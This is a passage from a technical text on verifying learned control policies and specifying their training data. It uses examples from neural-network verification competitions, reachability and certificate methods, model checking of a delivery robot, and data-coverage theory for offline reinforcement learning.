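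A pass supports only the claim that the system keeps the stated performance, on average, under noise of the tested kind and size. For a vehicle in a locked warehouse with well-maintained sensors, that may cover most of the requirement. It is no evidence of how the vehicle would perform on a wet floor or with a destination that has moved away from the wall, and very weak evidence of how it would perform against an opponent. Searching for the worst disturbance is a stronger test, but it shows only that performance can fall at least as far as it did in the search. Guaranteeing that no disturbance within the limits can lower performance further requires a certified bound, obtained by mathematical proof.

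## Verifiability: which properties of a learned policy can be shown to hold

A property $\varphi$ of a policy $\pi$ is verifiable, relative to an environment model $M$, a method and a budget, if the method can determine within the budget whether $\pi$ satisfies $\varphi$ in $M$. The method may show that the property holds, show that it fails, or stop without an answer. Inconclusive results are common and are not evidence for or against the property.

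Proving a property can depend heavily on the tool and the computing time available. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools that prove properties of neural-network controllers. In one test, a simulated four-rotor drone had to reach a set altitude within five seconds and stay there. Its starting positions and velocities could each lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA proved the property in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could not prove it for this starting range but succeeded when the range was a hundred times narrower.

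The environment model can change whether a property holds. Another test in the comparison concerns networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it avoids a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same networks but a pilot who always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, both tools found a near-collision.

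### Testing, statistical guarantees and proof

A test can disprove a claim that something never happens, but passing tests do not rule out failures in untested cases. How many violations testing misses depends partly on the number of inputs to the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on the same networks and properties. One of them, SobolBox, is in effect a very thorough test, which samples inputs and then searches near the most promising ones. It found 43 of the 47 violations that the best tools found on aircraft networks with five inputs, but only 215 of 647 on sentence classifiers with 30 inputs.

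A statistical guarantee bounds the probability of failure, with a stated confidence, for inputs from a stated distribution. One example is the confidence interval for the delivery vehicle's arrival rate, based on 602 arrivals in 1,000 trials. That interval does not apply if an opponent chooses the inputs, or in a warehouse where the vehicle starts somewhere else. A proof covers every case in the model, including those that random sampling would almost never produce.

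The competition also shows the risk of treating the two as equivalent. The tool NNV has an option for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and it probably used this option on 200 checks of an image classifier. It reported that the property held in 190 of them and came first on that benchmark. When the organisers rescored the results with a tolerance of one millionth for rounding errors, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and it came last.

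Verifying a policy is also different from training one with "verifiable rewards", a common term in language-model development for rewards based on a checker that decides whether a single output is correct. A property of the policy concerns every answer the model could give to every prompt in some set. If a perfect checker passes 10,000 answers, the developer knows that those answers are correct, but not whether the next one will be.

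### Bounding a network's outputs over a set of inputs

The most developed method treats the network as a mathematical function $f$ and asks whether $f(x)$ stays in a permitted set $Y$ for every $x$ in a set $X$. The following tiny network shows how it works:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1]$$

Each maximum is a ReLU, the most common type of artificial neuron, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the requirement is $y \le 1.5$. The simplest approach bounds each neuron separately. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so this approach can only show that $y$ lies between 0 and 2, which does not prove the requirement. The true maximum of $y$ is 1 because the two neurons are never active together, but bounding them separately ignores this.

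One remedy is to split the input range. The first neuron is always zero for $x$ between −1 and 0, and the second neuron is always zero for $x$ between 0 and 1. In each half $y$ is at most 1, so the requirement holds. Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a number. On this range, $\max(0,x) \le (x+1)/2$ and $\max(0,-x) \le (1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$ without splitting. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools have converged on combining both methods. They pass linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

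The historical test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a table of about two gigabytes, which engineers had calculated by solving a Markov decision process. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. The networks represent an optimised policy, but they learned it by imitation rather than trial and error. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons in six layers and five outputs. The outputs are scores for the possible turns, and the system recommends the turn with the lowest score. One of the ten standard properties is that the network never recommends "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

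In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced an algorithm for such checks in *Reluplex* and applied it to these networks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In the 2025 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, three tools settled all 186. They proved that the network satisfies the stated property in 139 checks and found an input that violates it in the other 47.

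The table compares this with other tests from the same competition, using the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
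| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every check on a network with 138 million parameters, but failed to settle over a third of the checks on transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Some of the checks on the large network let only one pixel vary, while those on the transformers let every pixel vary. Transformers also contain operations that straight lines approximate less closely than they approximate a ReLU. The comparison is slightly unfair because the proposers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 tests had removed most of the easy cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the next round, which again used standard file formats and hardware.

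The reliability of a proof also depends on the tool that produced it. One benchmark consists of 50 checks, each with a hidden violation. The competition's winner found all 50, but two other tools reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them, probably because those tools have bugs. The winner's developers designed the benchmark, which makes its perfect score less impressive, but the false proofs are still a problem. The organisers also found inputs that violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another because the machines round differently. In the longer term, they want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

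For the delivery vehicle, engineers could use this method to check a rule such as "if the obstacle is within 0.2 metres in front, the wheels do not both drive forward at more than half speed". A network with 48 inputs and two outputs is probably small enough for this. But the rule covers only a single decision, while SR3 limits collisions, which also depend on how the vehicle moves after each decision. The network does not include that movement.

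### Following the network and the vehicle together

Reachability analysis also accounts for how the system moves. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's outputs over that set, and uses the equations of motion to calculate a new set containing every state the system could be in one control step later. It then repeats this for each following step. If none of the sets touches a forbidden region, no trajectory from the starting set can reach one during those steps. The exact sets are usually impossible to calculate, so the method uses slightly larger sets that contain them.

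These small excesses can grow quickly. Suppose a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane changes by $x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.5\,u_k$, and its policy steers by $u_k = -x_k$. The distance then halves at every step. An analysis that starts from $x \in [-1,1]$ and bounds the steering separately finds $u \in [-1,1]$, and so $x_1 \in [-1.5, 1.5]$. After ten steps, it would allow distances of up to about 58, although the true distance is at most 0.001, because it ignores the fact that the vehicle steers left only when it is too far to the right. The competing tools preserve this kind of information by describing the sets with polynomials or linear bounds in the starting state, but they still lose some of it.

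In the 2026 comparison, four tools attempted 12 problems. The controllers, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, were far smaller than the networks that tools can analyse in isolation. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them.

One of the problems that nobody solved has a controller from reinforcement learning. It steers a spacecraft towards another one, and must keep its speed below a limit that shrinks with the distance:

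$$\text{speed} \le 0.2 + 2n \cdot \text{distance}, \qquad n = 0.001027$$

Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit for the required 40 seconds, but the sets CORA computed grew too large to prove this. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's nonlinear form. The starting conditions probably contribute too. The spacecraft may start as close as 70 metres in both directions, a distance of 99 metres, where the limit is 0.403 metres per second. Its starting velocity may be as high as 0.28 metres per second in both directions, a speed of 0.396. That leaves a margin of under 2%, so even a slight overestimate crosses the limit. With the range of starting velocities halved, the highest starting speed fell to 0.198 and JuliaReach completed the proof in about seven seconds.

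The environment model also includes the controller's timing. Most of the tools model the network as reading its sensors at fixed intervals and holding its output in between, while immrax models it as reacting continuously. The other three tools proved that a single pendulum swings into the required range in time, but immrax found that it arrives too late. Both results may be correct because the tools analyzed different systems.

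The delivery vehicle would be much harder to verify than any of these. The robot in the comparison's navigation problem starts within a square 0.2 units wide, always facing the same way, and has one obstacle in a fixed place. The delivery vehicle's start, goal, obstacle and eight unsafe zones can be almost anywhere, and a mission lasts up to 250 steps. Its requirements also permit some failures, so a proof that no placement leads to a collision would go further than SR3 requires. Such a proof would be impossible for this vehicle because it collides in some missions.

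### Certificates that replace the whole trajectory with one step

Instead of following the system step by step, engineers can look for a function whose value rules out bad outcomes. Write $F(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ for the state that follows $x$ when the policy is in control. To show that the system settles at a target state, say $x = 0$, they need a *Lyapunov function* $V$ that meets three conditions:

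$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq 0, \qquad V(F(x)) < V(x) \ \text{ for } x \neq 0$$

$V$ acts like a measure of remaining energy. If the conditions hold throughout a bounded region $\{x : V(x) \le c\}$, and $V$ and $F$ are continuous, then every trajectory that starts in the region stays there and approaches the target. For the lane-keeping vehicle, $V(x) = x^2$ works because its value falls to $0.25x^2$ after one step.

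To show that the system never enters an unsafe region, engineers need a *barrier certificate* $B$:

- $B(x) \le 0$ in every starting state
- $B(x) > 0$ in every unsafe state
- if $B(x) \le 0$, then $B(F(x)) \le 0$

The system starts where $B$ is at most zero, no step can take it out of that region, and all unsafe states lie outside it, so the system stays safe for a mission of any length. For a vehicle heading straight at a wall, a natural choice is the stopping distance minus the gap, $B = v^2/2a - d$, where $v$ is the speed, $a$ the braking deceleration and $d$ the distance to the wall. At 2 metres per second and one metre from the wall, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared is just sufficient, and $B = 0$. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, $B = 1$ and the vehicle hits the wall. The safety guarantee therefore depends on an accurate value of $a$.

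Finding the function is the hard part. Researchers often train a second network to serve as $V$ or $B$, check the conditions with a network verifier, and retrain it on any violations. The check is necessary because a trained certificate can be invalid. In the 2025 competition, one benchmark contained trained safety certificates for common control tasks with two to six state variables. The winning tool settled all 12 checks, finding six certificates valid and six invalid. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that a policy is unsafe, since a different function might have worked.

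In another benchmark, tools checked whether a Lyapunov function holds for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Of 80 checks on different parts of the region, the winning tool proved 68 and refuted 12. The benchmark's designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, which made the problem easier for the tools. The 68 proofs therefore apply only to that network's approximation of the drone's motion. To extend them to the real equations, someone would have to bound the difference between the two and show that the conditions still hold by at least that margin.

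SR3 needs a version that allows some collisions. If $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every collision state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next, then the probability of ever colliding from a starting state $x_0$ is at most $B(x_0)$. The vehicle would meet SR3 if the average of $B(x_0)$ over its random starting positions were at most 0.1, but nobody has published such a function for this vehicle.

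### Model checking the delivery vehicle

The vehicle's verification team used a fourth method, probabilistic model checking. It requires a Markov chain with a finite number of states, and calculates the probability of an event by solving equations. For the probability $p(s)$ of arriving from state $s$, these are

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,p(s')$$

with $p = 1$ on arrival, and $p = 0$ after a collision or once the energy has run out. The result is exact for the chain.

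The full state of the vehicle's world is far too detailed for this, so Imrie and colleagues reduced it to four items: the vehicle's situation (travelling, in an unsafe zone, collided or arrived), its remaining energy, its distance to the obstacle and its distance to the unsafe zones. They ran 5,000 simulated missions and estimated the probability of each transition from how often that transition occurred. The program PRISM then calculated an arrival probability of 60.4%, a collision probability of 5.8% and an average of 17.52 steps in unsafe zones. All three figures meet the requirements as the team interpreted them.

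This proof is about the estimated chain. The vehicle's network affects it only through the 5,000 missions, and PRISM treats the estimated probabilities as exact. If 60.4% is the share of 5,000 independent missions that arrived, its 95% confidence interval is about 59.0% to 61.8%, which includes values that fail SR1.

In fact, the model checker probably added nothing to a simple count. The vehicle uses one unit of energy per step whatever it does, so a state that records the energy also records the time. Let $N(s)$ be the number of missions that passed through state $s$, and $N(s,s')$ the number that went from there directly to $s'$. The chain's estimated transition probability is $N(s,s')/N(s)$. Its share of missions in $s'$ one step later is then

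$$\sum_s \frac{N(s)}{5000} \cdot \frac{N(s,s')}{N(s)} = \frac{N(s')}{5000}$$

which is the share that the team had already observed. Unless it grouped energy levels together or smoothed the counts, the 60.4% simply means that 3,020 of the 5,000 missions arrived. The same holds for the collisions and for the average time in unsafe zones.

A chain is more useful for questions about whole missions, but also riskier. Suppose half of all missions spend 15 steps in unsafe zones early on and another 15 later, while the other half avoid the zones entirely. Between these two periods, the four items are the same for all missions. The chain's state does not record the earlier stay, so the chain gives every mission a 50% chance of the later one. It therefore predicts 30 steps for a quarter of missions, 15 for half and none for a quarter. The average of 15 is correct, but the chain predicts that 25% of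 missions will exceed the limit of 20, when the true share is 50%. If SR2 is a limit on each mission, the team would have to include the number of zone steps so far in the state.

The four items also omit the distance to the goal. A vehicle ten centimetres from its goal and one on the other side of the area can share a state, so the chain cannot provide a meaningful probability that a vehicle will reach its goal from its current position.

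The printed formulas swap the numbers for collision and arrival, and they also don't account for the reported zone time of 17.52. The printed formula for zone time adds up the steps until the vehicle collides. PRISM normally returns infinity for such a sum if the event is not certain to happen, and neither a collision nor an arrival is certain, so the reported value must come from a different formula. Anyone repeating the verification from the paper would have to guess that formula.

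To prove something about the network itself, the team would need an abstraction that covers everything the network can do. The team could divide the possible sensor readings into cells, bound the network's outputs over each cell, and derive a range for each transition probability. Dividing each of the 48 readings into just "near" and "far" would give $2^{48}$ cells, about 280 trillion. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful abstractions of the environment, scale, and the limited range of properties that tools can express among the open challenges in verifying reinforcement learning.

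### Designing a system so that someone can verify it

If a trained policy is too complex to verify, developers can change how they train it or the system around it. The navigation problem in the 2026 comparison has two controllers of the same size, one of them trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. To train the other, developers represented each uncertain state as a set and adjusted the network to the whole set. CORA took 412 seconds to prove that the ordinary controller avoids the obstacle and reaches its goal, and 2.3 seconds to prove the same for the set-trained controller. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting area into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

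**Shields.** *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) places a separate component, called a shield, between the policy and the environment. Designers supply a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the system can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the system in those states. It can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the policy's choice when that choice is unsafe.

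The guarantee applies to any policy, including one that is still learning, because the proof concerns only the shield and the model. It fails if the real environment can do something that the model excludes. A conservative model avoids this, but it makes the shield block more harmless actions. The algorithm also has to go through the model's states, so it works best with small models.

For the delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues suggest a shield of the second type, which would override the network with a predefined safe action. It is not obvious what that action would be. Stopping prevents a collision with a stationary obstacle, but it uses energy, and a vehicle that stops inside an unsafe zone soon violates SR2. A shield added only after training could also take the vehicle into situations the policy has never seen, so the team would have to measure arrivals again with the shield in place.

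In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) train a simpler policy, a decision tree, to imitate a neural network, and deploy the tree instead. The tree chooses actions through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, and existing tools can check it efficiently. Their algorithm, VIPER, runs the tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches, and trains the next tree on these examples. The training data therefore includes states that the network never visited but the tree reaches through its own errors. VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward, so the tree can be less accurate where the choice of action hardly matters.

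With this method they obtained a tree that provably never loses a simple version of Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Each tree performed as well as the network. Both tasks have few inputs, each with a clear meaning, and few possible actions. The delivery vehicle has 48 readings and continuous wheel speeds, so its tree would probably be large, or noticeably worse than the network. The arrival rate is 60.2% and the threshold is 60%, so a drop of more than 0.2 percentage points would put it below the threshold.

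A runtime monitor checks the running system and raises an alarm, or switches to a simpler controller, when a stated condition occurs. This requires no proof about the policy, but the condition has to be measurable and the alarm has to come early enough. An alarm after 20 steps in unsafe zones would be too late for SR2 if the vehicle then needs another 10 steps to drive out.

False alarms are the main drawback of a monitor. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1% of time steps, and each one ends the mission. A successful mission takes about 89 steps, so false alarms would end about 8.5% of otherwise successful missions early. The arrival rate would fall from 60.2% to about 55%, causing the vehicle to fail SR1.

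### Limits from complexity and learning theory

The *Reluplex* paper also proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The reason is that a ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each clause lists three statements, at least one of which has to be true. If the variables $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron is enough to evaluate a clause:

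$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - \ell_1 - \ell_2 - \ell_3)$$

Each clause's value is 1 if at least one of its statements is true and 0 if none is. A few more neurons per variable can rule out values between 0 and 1. Checking whether the network can output "all clauses satisfied" then solves the puzzle, so a fast method for checking any network would also solve any such puzzle quickly.

This result concerns the hardest cases. The 2025 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved every one. A fourth solved all 50 puzzles that had a solution, but only 9 of the 50 that had none, where it had to rule out every combination. Engineers cannot predict from the size of a network whether a proof will take a second or a year, so a developer who relies on a proof should plan for not getting one. When a network controls a system for an unlimited time, the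 general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in all cases. Reachability tools avoid this by analysing only a fixed period of the system's operation, and certificate methods avoid it by allowing the search for a certificate to fail.

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin prove a limit on learning policies for goals written in linear temporal logic. An algorithm can learn a policy that is probably close to the best one, after a number of trials that does not depend on the environment's unknown probabilities, if and only if the goal is *finitary*. A goal is finitary if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the system has achieved it. "Reach the goal within 250 steps" is finitary, but "reach the goal eventually" is not.

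An example with two doors shows why. One door never opens, and the other opens on one attempt in a billion. A robot with unlimited attempts is certain to get through eventually if it keeps trying the second door. But after a million attempts at each, it will almost certainly have seen neither open and have no basis for choosing between them. Planning for more attempts does not help, because the probability could be even smaller. A limit of 250 attempts to get through removes the problem, because even the right door then gives the robot only a 0.000025% chance, and picking the wrong one loses almost nothing.

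The theorem covers algorithms that must work in every environment without any knowledge of its probabilities. A designer who knows more can avoid this limit. For example, if every door either never opens or opens on at least 1% of attempts, about 460 failures in a row are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that a door never opens. A designer can also accept an algorithm that finds the right policy in the long run, with no guarantee of when. The theorem does not apply to checking a given policy against a known model, where model checkers routinely handle "eventually". It also doesn't limit the delivery vehicle, because all three requirements apply only until the energy supply runs out.

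### What remains possible for language models

Of the benchmarks in the 2025 competition, the sentence classifiers are the closest to language models. Their designers took questions such as "are you a robot?", generated rephrasings with the same meaning, and used a language model to convert each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew a box around the rephrasings of each sentence and asked whether a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, classifies every point in the box correctly. Of the 1,080 boxes, 433 passed and 647 failed.

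Neither result fully answers the original question. The check may fail at a point that corresponds to no real sentence, and a pass does not cover rephrasings that fall outside the box. The proof also relies on the language model's conversion of sentences into numbers without verifying it. The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, which would leave the larger systems unverified.

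Large language models are hard to verify partly because they have billions of parameters, and partly because the properties that matter are hard to define. A useful property would have to hold for a meaningful set of prompts, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. For the aircraft networks, engineers could describe such a set as ranges of distance and speed. Nobody has an equally precise description of "all requests for dangerous advice", or of the answers that would count as safe, and faster verification tools would not provide one.

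Some narrower properties can be verified because they do not depend on the model's weights. If a coding agent runs on a computer with no network connection, it cannot send data over the internet, whatever text it produces. An engineer can use conventional methods to check the connection and the software that isolates the agent. This approach works like a shield and has the same weakness. The guarantee fails if the isolating software has a flaw that its designers did not consider. The guarantee also covers only actions that a rule can describe. For example, a rule can prevent an agent from deleting files outside its folder, but not from writing a subtly wrong program inside it.

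Developers can assess the quality of the text itself only by checking individual outputs or making statistical estimates. A proof checker, for example, can guarantee that a particular mathematical proof is correct. An estimate such as "at most 1% of answers to this kind of question are wrong" applies only to questions from the same distribution as the test set, so it does not cover users who deliberately search for bad answers.

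## Training data: specifying experience that the system partly generates itself

Banks and Ashmore argue in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019) that training data in a learned system replace the detailed requirements from which a programmer would otherwise write code. Most of a reinforcement learner's experience doesn't exist before training starts, so a team can't inspect it in advance the way it could inspect the images for a classifier.

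The delivery vehicle's experience depends on the current policy, the exploration rule that adds random variation to its actions, the reward that shapes later policies, and the simulator that calculates what happens next. If the developers raise the crash penalty, the vehicle learns to keep away from the obstacle, and later episodes contain fewer close encounters. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure, which deals with the data one stage before the reward, leaves this dependence unresolved. A language model also generates part of its own experience, since it learns from its own answers even when developers fix the prompts in advance.

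A data requirement for such a system therefore often has to cover the process that generates the data instead of a fixed data set. The original procedure for supervised learning produces data sets, whereas Imrie and colleagues' version produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan.

A training plan may allow an experience that never occurs. Suppose the vehicle can reach some goals only by making five particular turns in a row, and exploration produces each turn with a probability of 0.1. On average, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, so 500 episodes with one attempt each have about a 0.5% chance of including a success. Besides the plan, the team needs a requirement on the resulting log, such as a minimum number of successful attempts, and a rule for what to do if the log does not meet it.

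### Whether the experience is available

The team has to find out whether it can collect the experience at all, and at what cost and risk, before judging its quality. On a physical vehicle, even the trained policy's collision rate of about 7.6% would mean 38 crashes in 500 trips.

Banks and Ashmore give the example of a drone that has to detect when it has landed on rough ground. Engineers can record ordinary landings, but few would deliberately land an aircraft with broken sensors. They can use the recordings to generate artificial landings, including ones with sensor faults. This solves the shortage of data but creates a quality problem. If the recordings cover only a few types of weather, the generator may amplify that bias. Banks and Ashmore note that a gap in the data may lead to restrictions on the drone's use until engineers can collect more. Similarly, a team with no data from wet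 floors could keep its delivery vehicle off them.

### Relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) proposes four properties for judging data. Relevant data match the intended use, so German road signs are not relevant to a car for British roads. Accurate data are free of errors in measurement, labelling and recording. Balance concerns the proportions within the data, and completeness concerns how well the data cover the conditions the system will meet in use. A log with equal numbers of left and right turns is balanced in that respect but incomplete if the vehicle made them all on a dry floor.

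Imrie and colleagues apply the properties to a simulator and point out that they also matter for training on a physical system. The table extends them to recorded data.

| Property | Simulator | Real system | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Simulated inputs match those of the deployed system | The training site resembles the place of use | The records come from the same task and similar equipment |
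| Accuracy | Simulated motion matches real motion | Sensors are calibrated, and logs show what the motors did | States, actions and rewards are correct and in order |
| Balance | Training returns to important situations often enough | Staff stage situations that seldom arise | Routine operation does not crowd out everything else |
| Completeness | The simulator can produce all operating conditions | Trials include every type of floor, load and lighting | No large region of states and actions lacks records |

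For the delivery vehicle, one measurable requirement for each property might read as follows, with invented numbers:

- Relevance: "The 48 simulated range sensors shall have the same spacing, maximum range and update rate as those on the deployed vehicle."
- Accuracy: "Over 500 recorded one-second drives of the physical vehicle, the simulator shall predict the final position to within 2 centimetres in at least 95% of cases."
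- Balance: "At least 20% of training episodes shall start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle."
- Completeness: "Training shall include at least 30 episodes for every combination of obstacle distance (near, middle, far), goal distance (near, middle, far) and number of unsafe zones on the straight line to the goal (none, one, more)."

The completeness requirement has 27 combinations and so needs at least 810 episodes. The published plan starts with 500, so the team would have discovered the conflict before training anything.

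To be relevant, training data must also exclude information that the deployed system will not have. Ashmore and colleagues call the use of such information data leakage, and give the example of patient identifiers, which can have distinctive values for people already diagnosed. A simulator makes leakage easy because it holds the exact position of every object. If the developers fed those coordinates to the vehicle's policy, the policy would perform well in training and then fail on a vehicle that has only range sensors.

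In discussing data completeness, Ashmore and colleagues distinguish the inputs a system could receive in normal operation from those caused by faults elsewhere in the system or by an attack. They count a fly on a camera lens as normal operation and a cracked lens as a fault. The delivery vehicle has a single obstacle, so readings that show it both ahead and behind should never occur, but a broken sensor could produce them. Placing objects at random in a simulator with perfect sensors will not produce such readings. The team has to add sensor faults to the simulation deliberately, or show that another component stops the faulty readings before they reach the policy.

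### What the vehicle's training plan leaves rare

The vehicle's training plan places every object at a uniformly random unoccupied position in each episode. The team used its past experience to set the initial number of episodes at 500. It logs the total reward, arrivals, arrival times, collisions and time in unsafe zones, and uses these to decide whether to test the policy, continue training or start again.

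Uniform placement produces situations only in proportion to the space they take up. The ring between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle has an area of $\pi(0.3^2 - 0.2^2) \approx 0.16$ square metres. If we assume an arena of 3 by 3 metres, that is 1.7% of the floor, so only about nine of the 500 episodes would start there. The vehicle also passes the obstacle during other episodes, but the tests in which it missed its requirements were those the verification team started from this ring. Starting 20% of episodes there would raise the number to 100. The vehicle might then become too cautious elsewhere, so the team would still have to measure its arrival rate from ordinary starting positions.

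More episodes would also help with rare combinations, such as a goal behind the obstacle with unsafe zones on both sides. They would not help with wet floors, a second vehicle or a failed sensor, because the plan leaves these out.

The 500-step limit also affects the balance of the training data. Successful missions in the developers' tests took about 89 steps, while a vehicle that gets stuck in training can go on for 500. About 32% of test missions neither arrived nor crashed. If the same share of training episodes ran to the limit and the rest took 89 steps each, the stuck episodes would supply nearly three quarters of the training steps. Some of that experience may teach the vehicle how to get unstuck, but a requirement on balance should still specify whether it counts episodes or steps.

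The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* sets the objective of covering all operating scenarios in the defined environment, whether the system learns by operating or in a simulator. It also calls for evidence that performance does not fall significantly between training and test data. For this vehicle, a list of operating scenarios would probably have exposed the shortage of starts near the obstacle sooner than the training curves did.

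### Coverage in recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the developers cannot fill gaps by running more episodes. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, coverage is "inherited, not constructed". The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient, which *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines for a policy $\pi$ as

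$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}$$

Here $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of the policy's time steps in which it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu_D(s,a)$ is the share of the data made up of that state-action pair. A coefficient of 1 means the data match the policy's behaviour exactly.

Suppose a million hospital records contain 10 cases in which doctors gave a certain dose to a certain type of patient, and a new policy would make this choice in 10% of its decisions. The ratio is

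$$\frac{0.1}{10/1{,}000{,}000} = 10{,}000$$

so the coefficient is at least 10,000. A tenth of the policy's decisions would rest on 10 records. If about half of those patients recovered, the standard error of the recovery rate would be 16 percentage points, and the other 999,990 records would do little to reduce it. If the policy made the choice only once in a million decisions, the ratio would be 0.1 and the gap would hardly matter. If it made the choice at all and the records contained no such case, the coefficient would be infinite.

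The coefficient also affects how much data a learner needs. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the coefficient of the best policy, $C^*$. In the simplest setting, a single choice among several actions, the shortfall from the best action is at most about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for $N$ records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Raising $C^*$ from 2 to 10,000 therefore multiplies the records needed for the same bound by 5,000.

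Nobody can calculate $C^*$ exactly from the data, because it depends on the unknown best policy. A requirement can instead set a limit for the policy the team proposes to deploy. Even then, the team has to estimate which states the policy will visit and decide which records count as the same situation, since two records with 48 continuous sensor readings will almost never be identical. For the hospital, a practical version might be: "For every group of similar patients, the records shall contain at least 200 cases of any dose the policy recommends to more than 5% of the group."

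### What the data have to cover

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) surveys what theorists have proved about learning from recorded data. In supervised learning, examples that vary in every feature the model uses can be enough. With the same kind of data, the number of records an offline reinforcement learner needs may grow like $(d/2)^H$, where $d$ is the number of features and $H$ the number of steps. For 10 features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion records. One reason is that the learner usually estimates the value of a state from its own estimate for the next state, so errors pass backwards and can grow at every step. The data also have to show the path that leads to the reward.

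The strongest common condition on the data is all-policy coverage, which limits the concentrability coefficient of every possible policy. It is rarely realistic, because in a game like Go some policy can reach almost any position. Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover one policy, such as that of the human drivers who produced the data. Under further mathematical assumptions, the learner is then guaranteed to come close to that policy's performance, but it is not guaranteed to outperform it.

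Even all-policy coverage can be insufficient if the data include situations that cannot occur. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include cases where it sits on a shelf. The robot can never get there on its own, but the learner cannot detect this and may derive wrong values from those records. One remedy is to use complete trajectories from a policy that ran in the environment. The data should therefore keep whole episodes in order, with the policy that produced them, rather than only a shuffled collection of single steps.

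With partial coverage, the learner must also avoid actions that look good only because few records include them. Pessimistic methods subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated value, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ records. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 0.80 from 10,000 records and another has 0.90 from 10. With an allowance of exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$, the values become 0.79 and 0.58, and the learner chooses the first action. Pessimism makes poor coverage less dangerous, but the learner will miss the second action if it really is better.

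### Measured effects of data quality

Experiments show that the best kind of data depends on the algorithm and the task. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares 6,750 training runs in six environments using two measures of the training data. Trajectory quality is the average return in the data, and state-action coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs, both relative to a reference. Algorithms that learned values without staying close to the recorded behaviour needed high coverage. Imitating the recorded actions was competitive with the best offline methods when trajectory quality was high.

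Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, found that random data worked best for training a policy to assign factory jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. They trained the policy on schedules from simple rules, from a genetic algorithm (a search method that improves a population of solutions), from both together, and from random choices. The table shows how much longer the policy's schedules took than the best known ones.

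| Source of data | Best schedules from that source | Policy trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 14.1% | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.7% | 13.1% |
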